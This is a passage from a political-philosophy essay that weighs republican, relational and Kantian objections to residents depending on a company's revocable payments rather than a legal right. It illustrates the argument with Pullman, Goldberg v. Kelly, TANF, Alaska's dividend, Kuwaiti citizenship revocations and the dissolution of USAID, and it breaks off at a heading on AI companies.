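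None of these factors helps the residents much. The payments go on for life, no other employer or donor could replace them, and the money affects nearly everything a resident does. If ten companies competed to support a resident, she could easily leave any one of them. If the founder controlled only a $5,000 bonus on top of a guaranteed $55,000, the founder's power would be narrow. Kolodny's objection would be much weaker in either case.

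### A founder or a company

Kolodny holds that only natural persons can be superior or inferior to one another, and he thinks it a kind of category mistake to rank an individual below a collective body. On this view, the residents in our example may be subordinate to a founder who personally controls the payments, but they cannot be subordinate to a company that controls them, even if it pays the same amount and is just as free to stop.

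In practice, the difference is smaller than this suggests. Kolodny says that the state, without its "robes and badges", is other people, and that citizens can have a complaint about standing beneath the people who make its decisions. The same should be true of a company. Suppose the founder transfers control to a foundation whose nine directors decide the payments by majority vote. The residents are no longer beneath the founder, but they may now be beneath nine directors, each with less power than she had. If the founder keeps most of the votes, as founders of some AI companies do, the company's separate legal identity changes very little.

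This implication matters more when no particular person is in charge. Suppose a million shareholders abroad each have one vote in the company and never deal with the residents. Kolodny says that subordination arises only between people who interact in genuine relationships, so he may be unable to identify anyone to whom the residents are inferior, even though the shareholders could vote next month to keep the money.

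Pettit agrees with Kolodny that nobody ranks below a collective body, but replies that such bodies can still dominate people. A collective agent can form judgements, make plans and pursue its goals as circumstances change. His example is a local council, which would dominate the people of a neighbourhood if it had the power to discriminate against them. A company can do all this too, whoever owns it. Kolodny accepts that collectives can have power over people and that being subject to it may be objectionable, but he considers inferiority to a person the more obvious and serious complaint.

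Pettit is right about what matters most to the residents. On the day after the founder sold out to the million shareholders, they would have the same reason to worry about next year's income and the same reason to keep quiet. They might be glad to stop writing thank-you letters to her, and Kolodny's theory explains why this would be an improvement. But it would be a small one compared with having a right to the money. (Kolodny also says that republicans worry about mere possibilities, but the residents' dependence on the shareholders is real even if the shareholders never use their power.)

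Pettit's second criticism is that if subordination depends on attitudes, the people involved could end it without any change in the law. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, Torvald has power over his wife, Nora. On Pettit's reading of Kolodny, Torvald could end her subordination by having nothing but goodwill towards her and perhaps regretting his power. Nora could also end it by becoming indifferent or defiant, and would be partly to blame for it if she did not.

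This argument is weaker against Kolodny in the company example than in Nora's case. A founder who decides every month whether a million people get paid is exercising her power, however much she regrets it, and a resident who has rent to pay cannot choose not to worry.

According to Kolodny, officials can exercise power without being anyone's superior if they act only for impersonal reasons, live under their own decisions, answer to the people they govern and give those people equal influence. Pettit finds it unclear whether the law must impose these conditions or officials could meet them by choice. If choice is enough, a conscientious founder could meet them all and still be free to stop paying.

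### What would have to change

If the founder handed her decisions over to a large body of directors who changed every year, Kolodny would see some improvement, since no one person would stand far above the residents for long. Kant, Forst and Anderson would see hardly any, because the residents would still depend on other people's goodwill and have no say.

If the company signed a permanent contract that let every resident sue for $60,000 a year, Kant's main objection would be met so long as the state enforced the contract and stepped in if the company failed. Kolodny would also be largely satisfied, because the founder could no longer threaten anyone's income, though he might still object if her wealth gave her far more political influence or respect than other people. Anderson would be glad that the residents could now offend the company without risking their income, but she would still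 ask whether they could take part in the country's economic and political life. Forst would be the least satisfied, because the company would have written the terms alone and given the residents their rights in the same way it used to give them money.

To satisfy Forst, the residents would have to decide on the payment themselves, through institutions in which the company had no more influence than anyone else. A law they passed this way, providing the same $60,000, would also satisfy Kant. It would satisfy Kolodny too if the officials who administered it answered to the residents.

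Competition between several companies would address Kolodny's and Anderson's objections better than Kant's and Forst's. A resident who can easily switch companies has little reason to fawn on any of them and can leave one that mistreats her. But if every company were free to turn her away, she would still depend on charity, and she would have no more say in how the country divides its income.

Kant and Kolodny could accept $60,000 for everyone once the residents' position was secure. If $60,000 did not let the resident who needs a wheelchair take part as an equal, Anderson would want a larger payment for her. Forst would let the residents decide the amount, but the owners would have to justify to the residents whatever they kept.

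## Does power matter if it will probably never be used?

Reforms that give residents a secure claim or a say would have some drawbacks, and they may seem pointless if the company will almost certainly keep paying anyway. Republicans hold that people who depend on a giver's discretion are unfree even if the giver is reliable. The political philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think such a giver takes away very little freedom, because they measure freedom by what people will probably be able to do.

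### Freedom as what is likely to stay open

In *Social Power and Negative Freedom*, Carter (2007) assumes what he calls a pure negative conception of freedom. On this view, a person is unfree to do something only if other people have made it impossible for her. If her neighbour builds a three-metre wall that she cannot climb, she is unfree to enter his garden. If the wall is two metres high and she could climb it with a huge effort, she is free to enter. She is also free to enter if the neighbour opens a door in the wall and credibly threatens to kill her for using it, because the threat makes entering dangerous but not impossible.

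So a company that threatened to cut off its critics would leave every resident free to criticise it. But Carter distinguishes a person's specific freedoms, such as the freedom to criticise the company, from her overall freedom. He and Kramer hold that overall freedom depends on which combinations of actions are open to a person and how likely they are to stay open. Under the threat, a resident can criticise the company or collect $60,000 next year, but she cannot do both, so her overall freedom is reduced.

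Now suppose the company does not care about criticism, but each year there is a 1% chance it will permanently stop paying everybody. Almost any plan for next year that needs the money is 99% likely to remain possible, so the company's power makes residents only slightly less free. Longer plans are less secure. For example, a resident with a thirty-year mortgage has about a 74% chance of receiving the payments until she has paid it off. A legal right to the same money would make her freer only if it were likely to last longer than the company's goodwill.

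This view explains most of what is wrong with masters. Most of them use their power, and one who does not may die, go bankrupt or sell the people he enslaves to somebody worse. Even a kindly master restricts freedom if he would send men to bring back anyone who left for good, even if nobody has tried to. Carter and Shnayderman stress that liberals count interference that would follow from a series of actions a person might take. They borrow Joel Feinberg's comparison of liberties to railway lines, where some junctions lead to a main line with many further choices and others lead to a siding. An enslaved person may live comfortably while most of the network is closed to him.

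Liberals and republicans may therefore agree about who is unfree. *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?* (Carter 2008) gives two possible reasons. Domination may ultimately be the same thing as the unfreedom that liberals describe, or the two may be distinct but usually occur together, as they would if people with power over others generally used it. If they are distinct, the two sides should disagree about whether people are unfree when those with power over them reliably refrain from using it.

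### Goodwill and protection

A well-disposed company might have only a 1% chance of wanting to cut off a critic's income, with nothing to stop it. A hostile company might have a 20% chance of wanting to, but face courts that would block it 95% of the time. In both cases, the critic has a 1% chance of losing her income, so Carter and Kramer would call her equally free as far as this threat is concerned. Republicans ask what would happen if the company did turn against her, and by that standard she is far safer with the hostile company.

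Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, deny that republicans are indifferent to probability. Republicans want protection to be as reliable as possible in every situation where someone might wish to interfere, however unlikely that situation is. But a company that refrains from interfering only out of benevolence still dominates people, however benevolent it becomes.

Republicans cannot guard against every imaginable wish to interfere, since even a good court cannot stop someone who does not mind going to prison. Ingham and Lovett (2019) use a simple model in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action* to explain which wishes republicans may ignore. In the model, an agent interferes with a choice if it wants to prevent that choice enough to accept the consequences. If the punishment for holding someone captive in her own house is a long prison sentence,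 only a deranged person would do it, and we can usually ignore the possibility that a housemate is that deranged.

The company would not need such a strange motive to cut off a critic. Mild annoyance or ordinary greed would be enough, because the company would face no penalty and would save $60,000 a year. This gives republicans a principled reason to treat legal protection differently from goodwill. Carter could reply that we worry about ordinary motives because they are common, which is again a point about probability. That is true of companies in general, but probability gives us no reason to worry about a company that we know to be free of such motives. To object in that case, republicans have to say that residents should not need to depend on the company's character, however good it is.

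### The argument from flattery

Pettit argues that power matters even if it will probably never be used. If people became freer whenever interference became less likely, they could free themselves by flattering whoever might interfere. A resident could write admiring letters to the company's founder, reduce her chance of losing her income from 10% to 1%, and count herself freer. Pettit thinks this is absurd, because she has adapted to the founder's power but is still under it. In a passage quoted in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017), he says that people cannot make themselves free "by cozying up to the powerful and keeping them sweet".

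Carter and Kramer have a good reply. The resident could already flatter the founder and get paid, and her letters have not made her able to criticise the founder and still get paid. In Feinberg's railway metaphor, she has chosen a safe line without adding any track. So the probability view does not imply that flattery makes her free.

The reply does not cover every case. After years of letters, the founder might grow so fond of the resident that she would keep paying her whatever the resident said. Carter and Kramer would then have to say that flattery had made the resident freer, since she could criticise the founder and keep her income. Pettit would still object that she can do so only because the founder is fond of her. But someone who does not already share his view may think she is freer, since she can now safely say things in public that she could not say before. Pettit's argument here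 assumes what it was meant to prove, that goodwill cannot make anyone free.

Pettit's objection to the probability view has even less force if flattery cannot influence the founder. Suppose she reads no letters, meets no residents and decides about the payments on her own principles. Nobody could become freer by flattering her, so Pettit cannot use her case to show that the probability view has absurd results. Simpson describes a similar example from Kramer, in which a gentle giant could overpower all his neighbours but lives apart from them, foraging and meditating. Kramer thinks the giant dominates his neighbours without making them any less free.

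The residents are worse off than the giant's neighbours because they live on the founder's money. If there is a 10% chance that she will stop paying next year, they have good reason to fear her, but no reason to flatter her. Pettit's eyeball test covers fear as well as deference, so he can still object. But the probability view explains this fear just as well, and also why it should shrink as the chance gets smaller. Pettit agrees that people will worry more when interference is more likely. He adds that they have reason to worry about the power itself, however unlikely its holder is to use it, which may be right but is not shown by the argument from flattery.

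Flattery is not always evidence of domination either. Lovett and Pettit say that someone may defer to a person with the deciding vote on her pay rise, and that this reason to defer does not come from a power to interfere. A defender of the company could say that all its payments are like the pay rise, but the comparison fits a bonus better than money that residents need for food and rent.

Carter's own theory gives less weight to the difference between rewards and penalties. He points out that an offer of $10,000 not to park somewhere will usually influence a driver more than the threat of a $10 fine. So we could call the payments rewards and still not know how much pressure the company could put on people.

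### Could anyone escape domination?

Critics also say that the republican view counts too many people as unfree. If power makes people unfree even when its holder will almost certainly never use it, perhaps everyone is unfree all the time.

Simpson imagines three masters and a slave. No master is strong enough to interfere with the slave alone, but any two could together. If one is eager to interfere and the other two refuse to help, the slave depends on the goodwill of those two. If all three are benevolent, he is safer, because two of them would have to change their minds instead of one. But he still has reason to stay on good terms with them, and only their benevolence protects him. Simpson concludes that they dominate him by Pettit's own standards.

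In a more realistic version, a Dalit, a member of the group at the bottom of India's caste hierarchy, takes water from a village well. Within living memory, upper-caste villagers might have lynched him for it. Now every villager has rejected the caste system, and he pumps the water without thinking of danger. Yet only the villagers' convictions have changed, and Pettit does not accept convictions as a check on power. Enough neighbours acting together could overpower almost anyone, so Simpson argues that republican freedom is impossible, even in a society of saints.

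Republicans might answer that unorganised groups have no real powers. But Pettit relies on the people's power to resist a government that ignores them, and Simpson argues that they must have this power before they start to resist. He compares them to holidaymakers who could form a human chain to reach a swimmer in trouble. It would be odd to say that the holidaymakers lack the power to save him until they have linked arms. If they already have it, then people who have not yet formed a crowd also have the power to attack someone.

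In a passage that Pettit quotes, Kolodny asks what would happen if everyone else, including companies and states, chose to encroach on you. They would plausibly succeed. If that is enough for domination, no constitution could prevent it. Kolodny takes this as a reason to worry about inferiority rather than domination, since he thinks inferiority depends on what happens in the actual world.

If the critics are right, the case for the $45,000 law looks much weaker. The law would protect residents from the company but leave them at the mercy of one another, so republicans could not say it made them free.

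### The power to act and the chance to organise

Lovett and Pettit reply that people who could interfere if they got together do not necessarily have the power to interfere now. In their example, a woman jogs through a park every evening. Any two people who live nearby could attack her successfully, though one alone could not. Even if two of them want to, they cannot act together unless each knows that the other wants to, each knows that the other knows this, and both know of a plan, such as where to meet. In a healthy society, even asking someone else to join is risky. So the two do not dominate the jogger, although they might come to.

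A group can also dominate someone without wanting to harm him. In the early twentieth century, a Black man might have entered a café in the American South where all the other customers were white. Each of them knew that if one told him to leave, the others would help throw him out. They dominated him even if they let him finish his coffee, because they could have thrown him out if they had wanted to. Lovett and Pettit call such a group a capable team. Simpson's benevolent masters dominate the slave if they are like these customers, but not if they are like the strangers near the park.

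The same distinction explains how citizens can control a government without dominating one another. If they know that others will join a protest against an abuse of the constitution, and civic groups are ready to organise it, they already have the power to resist. This does not give them the power to attack a neighbour, because the same people would probably condemn anyone who tried to organise an attack.

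Pettit distinguishes between cases where an existing agent can interfere with you and cases where some agent might later acquire that power. You should worry about interference in both cases, and worry more the likelier it is. But you are under someone's power now only if that agent already exists and can interfere.

The company in the example could stop the payments today, because it has directors, a procedure for making decisions and control of the bank accounts. It would still have this power if the founder sold it to a million shareholders who had never met, because each would know when the next vote was due and what they could decide in it. Suppose instead that a hundred thousand residents secretly wanted to take away immigrants' payments. The immigrants would have something to fear, but they would not be under the residents' power until those residents learned of one another and had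 some plan. If the residents formed a party and drafted a bill, they would be much closer to having that power.

The legislature already meets and votes, unlike the unorganised public, so the residents still have to control it to be free. Pettit's distinction answers only the charge that the residents would dominate one another just by being able to organise.

It does answer that charge, but it somewhat weakens the argument from flattery. Lovett and Pettit concede that if the three masters could easily agree on a plan, the slave might have good reason to fear and defer to them, although they do not yet dominate him. They attribute this to the probability that the masters will acquire the power to dominate him. Flattery is therefore only a rough guide to domination, since people can have good reason to flatter a group that does not dominate them, and a founder who ignores letters can dominate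 people who have no reason to flatter her.

Pettit's requirement that a dominating agent know about its power also has an odd consequence. If the directors wrongly believe an old contract obliges them to pay, then on his account they do not dominate the residents until their lawyers discover the mistake. He can say that the residents were insecure all along, but Carter could make the same complaint, since it is about what was likely to happen.

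Simpson instead thinks that freedom must be compatible with living under other people's power, provided they restrain themselves well enough, and that no institutions can protect us without civic virtue. The $45,000 law does need honest judges and voters who will defend it. But relying on many people who can check one another is different from relying on one founder. A resident can appeal to a higher court if a judge takes a bribe, but has no recourse if the founder changes her mind.

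### A giver certain never to stop

We can remove the risk by supposing that everyone knows the founder will never stop paying, whatever the residents say or do. Nobody could know this about a real founder, who will eventually die and leave the company to someone else. But the case helps separate objections to the risk from objections to the power.

The reason the founder is certain to continue matters. Simpson notes that Pettit accepts an internal restraint as a check if it is disabling, like a phobia. If the founder were psychologically incapable of ordering the company to stop the payments, or had locked them into a system nobody could alter, she would have no power to stop them and republicans would have no complaint about it. The harder case is a founder who could give the order tomorrow but never will, because she thinks it would be wrong.

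Carter and Kramer would find no loss of freedom here. The founder is certain not to block any plan that depends on the payments, so residents are freer in that respect than they would be under a law that the legislature might repeal. Luck egalitarians can no longer complain about fear or unequal risk. They can still object that the founder had far greater opportunities than anyone else, an objection that applies whether or not she would stop paying.

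Rawls's difference principle, applied to income alone, now favours the founder's $60,000 over the law's $45,000. Voters can also support a tax on the company without fearing for their incomes, which removes one of the best Rawlsian arguments against the founder's arrangement. Rawls could still object that the residents have no entitlement under public rules, and that the founder has great authority, which she would have to justify to the people with the least.

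Kolodny may have few objections left. Lovett and Pettit quote his earlier view that there is no hierarchy or subordination if the powerful are "resolutely disposed to refrain" from interfering. If the payments run automatically and the residents neither worry about them nor feel grateful, the founder's power over their incomes hardly affects how they relate to her. The founder may still have more influence over other people, or get more respect than she deserves. Anderson would find that the residents can speak freely and leave bad jobs, but she could still ask whether they take part in the country's economy other than by receiving money.

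Pettit, Lovett, Kant and Forst would still object to the arrangement. For Pettit, the residents depend on the founder's permission, even though she will never withdraw it. For Lovett, the problem is that no rule constrains her. On the Kantian argument, the state has left the residents to rely on charity, and Forst would say that they have had no part in deciding the terms. These objections concern what the residents can claim and who makes the decisions, and none of them now depends on a risk that someone will lose a payment.

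Simpson fears that the dispute about freedom may end in a standoff. Both sides agree that the founder could stop the payments and that she will not. He points out that the residents seem unfree when a sentence ends with what she could do, and free when it ends with her restraint. Choosing between these wordings may do little to resolve the dispute, so it is more useful to ask what the residents would gain from changing the arrangement.

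An enforceable right to the same $60,000 would add little to the residents' security, since they already know the money will come. It would give them the status of people who are owed the money, which some of them may value a great deal. A share in the decision would also let them change what they receive. If a resident's wheelchair became $5,000 a year more expensive to maintain, she could demand a hearing instead of hoping that the founder was interested. And if most residents would rather have $55,000 and a cleaner river, they could choose that, whereas a perfectly reliable founder guarantees them only the $60,000.

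## What has happened to benefits that could be withdrawn

No real giver is as certain to continue as the founder in the last example. Companies and governments have often cut benefits that people had relied on for years, and five cases show how they did it and what the recipients could do about it. We chose only cases in which a benefit was withdrawn, so we cannot use them to estimate how often givers stop. That would require a list of revocable benefits that also included those nobody has cut.

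### A model town in a depression

George Pullman's company, which made railway sleeping cars, owned a town near Chicago where many of its workers lived. The company provided free parks and recreation grounds, rent-free rooms for a library, and a theatre and churches for a nominal sum, according to the dissenting judges in the Illinois Supreme Court case *People ex rel. Moloney v. Pullman's Palace Car Co*.

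In the depression of 1893 the company's orders fell sharply. Between September of that year and May 1894 it cut wages by about 25% on average but did not reduce rents or managers' salaries, as the United States Strike Commission reported in *The Pullman Strike*. Suppose a worker had earned $12 a week and paid $4 in rent. After a 25% cut he earned $9, and the money he had left after rent fell from $8 to $5, a drop of more than a third.

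In a statement reproduced in the Illinois State Museum's *In a House Divided, 1850-1890* (1996), the company replied that its rents gave a poor return on the investment and that jobs and housing were "in no way tied together". It also pointed out, in *The Strike at Pullman*, that only a third of its shop employees were tenants. The commission was not persuaded. Workers believed that the company would favour its tenants when work was slack, so the fear of losing their jobs kept them living in its houses as long as any were vacant. The commission put the rents 20 to 25% higher than those for similar accommodation nearby, leaving aside the town's attractive appearance and sanitation.

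The workers had almost no recourse. The commission wrote in *The American Railway Union* that they could "work or quit on the terms offered". The company refused to deal with unions or to accept arbitration. Pullman said that the shops were running at a loss, that he knew this to be true, and that no third party's opinion could change it. He may have been right about the losses, but Forst objects that the people whose wages depended on the claim had no way to test it.

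They went on strike in May 1894. The American Railway Union refused to handle trains with Pullman cars in support, which crippled rail traffic across the country. A federal court ordered the union to stop, and the government sent in thousands of marshals and soldiers. Dozens of people died in the fighting around Chicago, according to the National Park Service's *The Strike of 1894*, and the boycott collapsed in July. In *Losses and Crimes During the Pullman Dispute*, the commission estimated that some 3,100 Pullman employees had lost at least $350,000 in wages, or about $113 each. Anyone who wanted work at Pullman afterwards had to leave the union.

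Eugene Debs, the union's president, told the strikers that Pullman's paternalism was like a slaveholder's interest in his "human chattels". The comparison was exaggerated, since the workers could leave, and Debs was poorly placed to make it as head of a union that admitted only whites. But the company did resemble a kindly master in one respect, because it made little effort to evict the strikers or collect their overdue rent, although many were destitute. The strikers kept their homes because the company, their opponent in the strike, chose not to evict them.

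The law did eventually limit the company's power, though the residents had not sought this. The Illinois attorney general brought a quo warranto case, which requires a party to show by what authority it exercises a power. In October 1898 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled for the state, with three judges dissenting, and the company had to sell the land it did not use for industry. It sold most of the town in 1907, and residents had the first option to buy. The company was no longer landlord to those who bought, but it was still their employer, and in 1904 it had locked out its union workers and defeated them easily.

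The commission concluded in the *Report on the Chicago Strike* (Teaching American History) that employers should recognise unions, consult their workers and give reasons for any wage cuts. Like the workplace republicans, it relied on giving workers a say. But an employer who followed this advice voluntarily could stop in the next depression.

### Hearings for welfare recipients

In 1935 the US government began to help states pay cash to poor families with children, under a programme later named Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC). The states had considerable discretion, and some refused to pay if a child was born outside marriage or if there was a "man in the house", until the federal government and the Supreme Court stopped them in the 1960s, as the Congressional Research Service's *PRWORA at 30* (2026) explains.

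In *The New Property*, the legal scholar Charles Reich (1964) saw a general problem in this sort of power. He called government "a gigantic syphon" that draws in revenue and pours out benefits, contracts and licences. Property had traditionally protected individuals from the state, but people whose livelihoods came from the state lacked that protection. Resnik (2020), in *Constituting Security and Fairness*, says Reich wanted the law to treat such benefits as rights instead of "largess", and to limit how governments could hand them out or take them back. Reich's argument is close to Pettit's but predates the republican revival by decades.

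In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court adopted part of it. New York City residents had sued because officials had stopped their welfare payments, or were about to, without a hearing. One of them, Juan DeJesus, had lost his aid for refusing counselling for drug addiction, although he said he did not use drugs. Officials restored his payments the day after he filed his complaint, but never settled whether he used drugs.

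After the suits began, the city introduced a new procedure. A caseworker who thought someone was ineligible would consult a supervisor, who sent the recipient a letter. The recipient then had seven days to ask a higher official for a review, and could make his case only in writing. If he lost, his aid stopped at once, though he could still get an oral hearing afterwards. The rules set limits of 10 working days for the hearing and another 12 for the decision. The officials' side conceded that they did not keep to these limits. Even if they had, a person with no savings might have gone more than four weeks without money for food.

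The Court held that this was unconstitutional. Officials had to hear the recipient in person before they stopped the payments. They had to give him notice and reasons, let him question the witnesses against him, and let him bring a lawyer if he could find one. The person who decided had to be impartial and could not have helped make the original decision. The Court remarked that welfare was "not mere charity". It also suggested, in a footnote quoting Reich at length, that such benefits might be more like property than gifts.

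Justice Hugo Black, in dissent, kept calling the payments gratuities. He found it hard to believe that a promise of charity belonged to the person who had received it. He also objected that the government would have to keep paying cheats until it held a hearing. This objection has some force, since the state could rarely recover the money. But without a hearing, an official cannot reliably tell a cheat from someone like DeJesus, who may have been telling the truth.

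Pettit's example of a parent at the mercy of a capricious counter clerk describes the problem that *Goldberg* addressed. After the ruling, a clerk who disliked a recipient could no longer cut her off without giving reasons that she could challenge before someone else. But the Court described the benefits as a statutory entitlement for people who qualified, and Congress could rewrite the statute.

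### The end of the entitlement

President Bill Clinton vetoed two bills that would have replaced AFDC, then signed a third in August 1996. The new programme, Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), gives each state a fixed grant. Under the heading "No individual entitlement", the United States Code's *Block Grants to States for Temporary Assistance for Needy Families* (2023) states that the law "shall not be interpreted to entitle any individual or family to assistance". A separate clause ended all entitlements under the old programme from October 1, 1996. Congress removed the federal entitlement to family cash aid that *Goldberg* had protected, without overruling the decision itself.

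The number of families receiving cash aid fell by about 82%, from a peak of 5.1 million in March 1994 to under 924,000 in December 2025. In 1996, 68 of every 100 poor families got cash aid, compared with 21 in 2023, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Trends in State TANF-to-Poverty Ratios*. The figure ranges from 65 in California to 2 in Texas and Arkansas. States may spend the grant on many other things, and in 2024 cash assistance and similar aid made up less than 24% of the programme's spending.

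The decline had other causes besides the loss of the entitlement. The law also introduced time limits and stricter work requirements, and more single mothers took jobs. The harm is disputed too. Deep poverty (an income below half the poverty line) rose from 5.4% to 7.4% among children of single mothers between 1995 and 2005, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Thirty Years of Evidence Show TANF Policies Reduced Access to Cash Assistance*. The center favours more generous aid, but it reports that other programmes later offset some of the damage. CLASP's *Thirty Years of Temporary Assistance for Needy Families* (2026) says that child poverty has fallen over the three decades if we count non-cash benefits.

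The poverty rate can fall even as some people who lose a benefit become poorer. In 11 pilot programmes in the 1990s, researchers compared families who had to meet a work requirement with similar families who did not. On average, the requirement reduced poverty by 2.1 percentage points but increased deep poverty by 2.9 points. Some parents found work and rose above the poverty line, while others ended up with neither wages nor benefits.

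Congress also reduced the grant's value without voting to. It fixed the amount in 1996 and has not adjusted it for inflation, which has since halved what the money buys. The same would happen under our $45,000 law if the legislature never adjusted the amount. After thirty years of similar inflation, residents would still have an enforceable right to $45,000, but it would buy what $22,500 buys today, which is less than the $25,000 we assumed a person needs to live without taking orders.

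In *A New New Property*, the legal scholar David Super concludes that procedural rights have been largely ineffective for poor people, and that Reich's main goal of giving recipients the security of property owners remains unmet. This is right about security against Congress, but it may understate the value of the hearings. A mother who keeps her payments by showing at a hearing that a caseworker made a mistake has gained a good deal, even if Congress abolishes the programme years later.

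### Half a dividend in Alaska

Alaska saves some of its oil wealth in the Permanent Fund and pays residents a yearly dividend from the earnings, an arrangement that some proposals for sharing income from AI would copy. The formula for the dividend had been in state law for more than three decades by 2016. The legislature appropriated money under the formula that year, but Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of it (Alaska Supreme Court, *Wielechowski v. State*, 2017). Residents got $1,022 each, about half of what they would otherwise have received (Anchorage Daily News, *Supreme Court upholds Gov. Walker's veto of half of Permanent Fund dividend*, 2017).

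State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, saying the law required the fund to make nearly $1.4 billion available for dividends, as Bohrer (2017) reported in *Alaska Supreme Court upholds Walker's veto of PFD funds*. The state constitution generally stops lawmakers from reserving revenue for a particular purpose in advance, but the plaintiffs argued that the 1976 amendment behind the fund, combined with the dividend law, created an exception. Under that exception, they said, the state had to pay the dividends automatically and the governor had no appropriation to veto, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *Alaska Supreme Court upholds Gov. Walker's 2016 veto* (2017).

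The court unanimously disagreed. According to Justia's summary of *Wielechowski v. Alaska* (2017), it found no such exception in the amendment, so any use of the fund's income has to go through the normal budget process, including the governor's veto. The statutory formula set the size of the dividend, but residents had no claim to the money until legislators had appropriated it and the governor had let the appropriation stand.

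Still, Alaskans were in a much better position than Pullman's workers. An independent court heard their argument and gave reasons for rejecting it, and they could vote against the governor. Walker also had to defend the cut to the people who lost money by it. The Associated Press (2017) reported that he called it "by far" his most difficult decision in office but said it was necessary if there were to be future dividends. On Pettit's account, the dividend is insecure for any one resident, but residents together at least partly control the power over it. Lovett could add that the governor acted within a public procedure.

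### Losing Kuwaiti citizenship

For decades, Kuwait has given its citizens free health care and schooling, help with housing and good access to government jobs, paid for mostly by oil. Kuwaitis have had less control over their government than Alaskans have over theirs. They elected a parliament, but the emir chose the prime minister, and in May 2024 he dissolved the parliament and suspended parts of the constitution.

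Kuwait's government has also been revoking people's citizenship since 2024. In June 2026 it took citizenship from 2,192 people in seven decrees (Arab Times, *Kuwait Strips Citizenship from 2,192 Individuals*, 2026). It did the same to 30 people in August (Arab Times, *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 30 people*, 2026), 415 in October, including a billionaire (The National, *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 415 people in latest crackdown*, 2026), and 33 in December (Arab Times, *Kuwait Revokes Citizenship of 33 Individuals*, 2026). These four rounds affected 2,670 people, about one in 560 of Kuwait's roughly 1.5 million citizens (The National, *Kuwait revokes citizenship of more than 2,000 people in latest crackdown*, 2026), and the total since 2024 is higher.

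People who lose their Kuwaiti citizenship also lose the legal basis for most of the benefits that depend on it. The government may let them keep some of these benefits, which then become discretionary. They have little recourse, because Kuwaiti law has generally kept the courts from reviewing decisions about nationality.

The government presents the revocations as part of a national review of citizenship files. Some of the people affected may well have obtained their citizenship improperly, and a state can reasonably correct its records. As with Black's argument about cheats, the answer is that without an independent hearing, a person with a valid claim has no reliable way to show that the officials are wrong.

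The Kuwaiti case also shows that a giver can take a benefit away from some people without cutting it for everyone else. The government can remove a few hundred people at a time from the group that qualifies, while most citizens keep everything they had. The company in our example could punish its critics the same way, by deciding that they were no longer residents and continuing to pay $60,000 to everyone it still counted as a resident.

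### The dissolution of USAID

The United States Agency for International Development (USAID) was created in the early 1960s and was once the world's largest humanitarian donor. The US typically spent about 1% of its federal budget on foreign assistance. ABC News' *What to know about USAID* (2026), an Associated Press report, cites a study in *The Lancet* that credited USAID programmes with preventing 91 million deaths in the first two decades of this century. President Donald Trump considered the agency wasteful and badly run, and had his administration cut off much of its funding in 2025 and dissolve it.

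Most of the people who depended on the aid lived abroad and could not vote in American elections. They had never had a right to the food and medicine. The United States was the kind of outside giver that Rawls's two principles did not cover, and the recipients had less recourse than those in any of the other cases.

Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, and Elon Musk, who led the effort to close USAID, have both said that no deaths have been linked to the cuts. *Trump's team says 'no children' died from USAID cuts* (Daniel, Augustine and colleagues, 2026) describes three children who died after the funding stopped, and whose parents say the loss of medical services played a part. The Associated Press has found that children died in Myanmar, Nigeria and Somalia after cuts to food rations and nutrition programmes, and that more babies and pregnant women were dying in Nepal after cuts to programmes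 that provided prenatal care. Any single death may have several causes, but given this much reporting from different countries, the claim that no deaths are linked to the cuts is not credible.

The size of the toll is much less certain. In *Update on Lives Lost from USAID Cuts*, Kenny and Sandefur (2025) estimate between 500,000 and 1 million lives lost based on the fall in outlays (money actually spent), and a potential loss of between 670,000 and 1.6 million based on the fall in obligations (money the government has committed to spend). These are modelled figures, and nobody has counted the deaths. The UCLA Fielding School of Public Health's *Research finds more than 14 million preventable deaths* reports a forecast of additional deaths by 2030, which is more speculative still because governments and other donors have time to respond.

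Better figures may never exist, because the cuts eliminated the jobs of many of the front-line workers who recorded deaths. The Center for Global Development's *We Don't Know the Impact of Humanitarian Aid Cuts* also reports that representative data from humanitarian settings are lacking. The giver's decision therefore removed some of the evidence people would need to hold the giver to account.

The State Department says that it has made aid more efficient, that the US still spends more on health and humanitarian assistance than any other country, and that others should contribute more. The last point is fair, but it did not help a clinic that ran out of medicine before another donor appeared. The US now increasingly gives health aid directly to foreign governments in return for concessions, such as access to their health data, which are hard to refuse for a government that has just seen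 the aid stop.

### Sixty good years

A defender of discretionary benefits could emphasise how long these arrangements lasted. AFDC ran for 61 years and USAID for more than sixty. Alaska's formula was over thirty years old when the governor cut the dividend, and Pullman's workers had gone more than a decade without organising over their wages, rents or treatment. People would have been much worse off if they had refused these benefits because someone might withdraw them. Even the higher of Kenny and Sandefur's estimates is less than 2% of the 91 million deaths that USAID is said to have prevented.

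This is strong evidence that revocable help is usually better than no help. It is weaker evidence for preferring $60,000 from the company to $45,000 by right, because the $45,000 is secure. The long record of help also contributed to the harm when the help stopped. A clinic that has relied on one donor for twenty years has had little reason to look for another, so it may be less prepared to lose that donor than if the donor had been unreliable from the start.

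Bad character also explains less of what happened than the philosophers' examples might suggest. Pullman cut wages in a depression, and Walker cut the dividend during what his attorney general called a "fiscal crisis" (*Alaska Supreme Court Upholds Governor's Veto*, 2017). Congress had argued about welfare for decades, and USAID was dissolved under a new president who thought it wasteful. Knowing that a founder is kind would do little to help us predict what her company would do in a recession or under her successor. Carter and Kramer can explain this as a matter of probability, but their measure should account for timing, because a giver short of money is most likely to stop in the same bad year when recipients have no other source of help.

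Legal guarantees alone did not protect people either. AFDC families had a statutory entitlement, Alaskans had a statutory formula and Kuwaitis had citizenship, and all of them lost something to whoever controlled the law. The Alaskans may have fared best because every eligible resident gets the dividend, so a governor who cuts it offends most of the electorate. AFDC families were a small minority even at the programme's peak. Five cases are too few to establish that benefits for everyone are safer, and a government can get around that protection by changing who qualifies, as the Kuwaiti revocations show.

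For the $45,000 law to secure anything for long, the amount should rise with prices, and anyone officials want to exclude should get a hearing before her payments stop. The law also has to be hard for a temporary majority to repeal. After losing in court, Wielechowski urged Alaska's lawmakers to put the old dividend formula in the state constitution, where no governor could veto it. The legislature would have had to approve the change before the public could, and would have given up some of its control over the money by doing so.

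## What AI companies and their owners offer, and who can withdraw it

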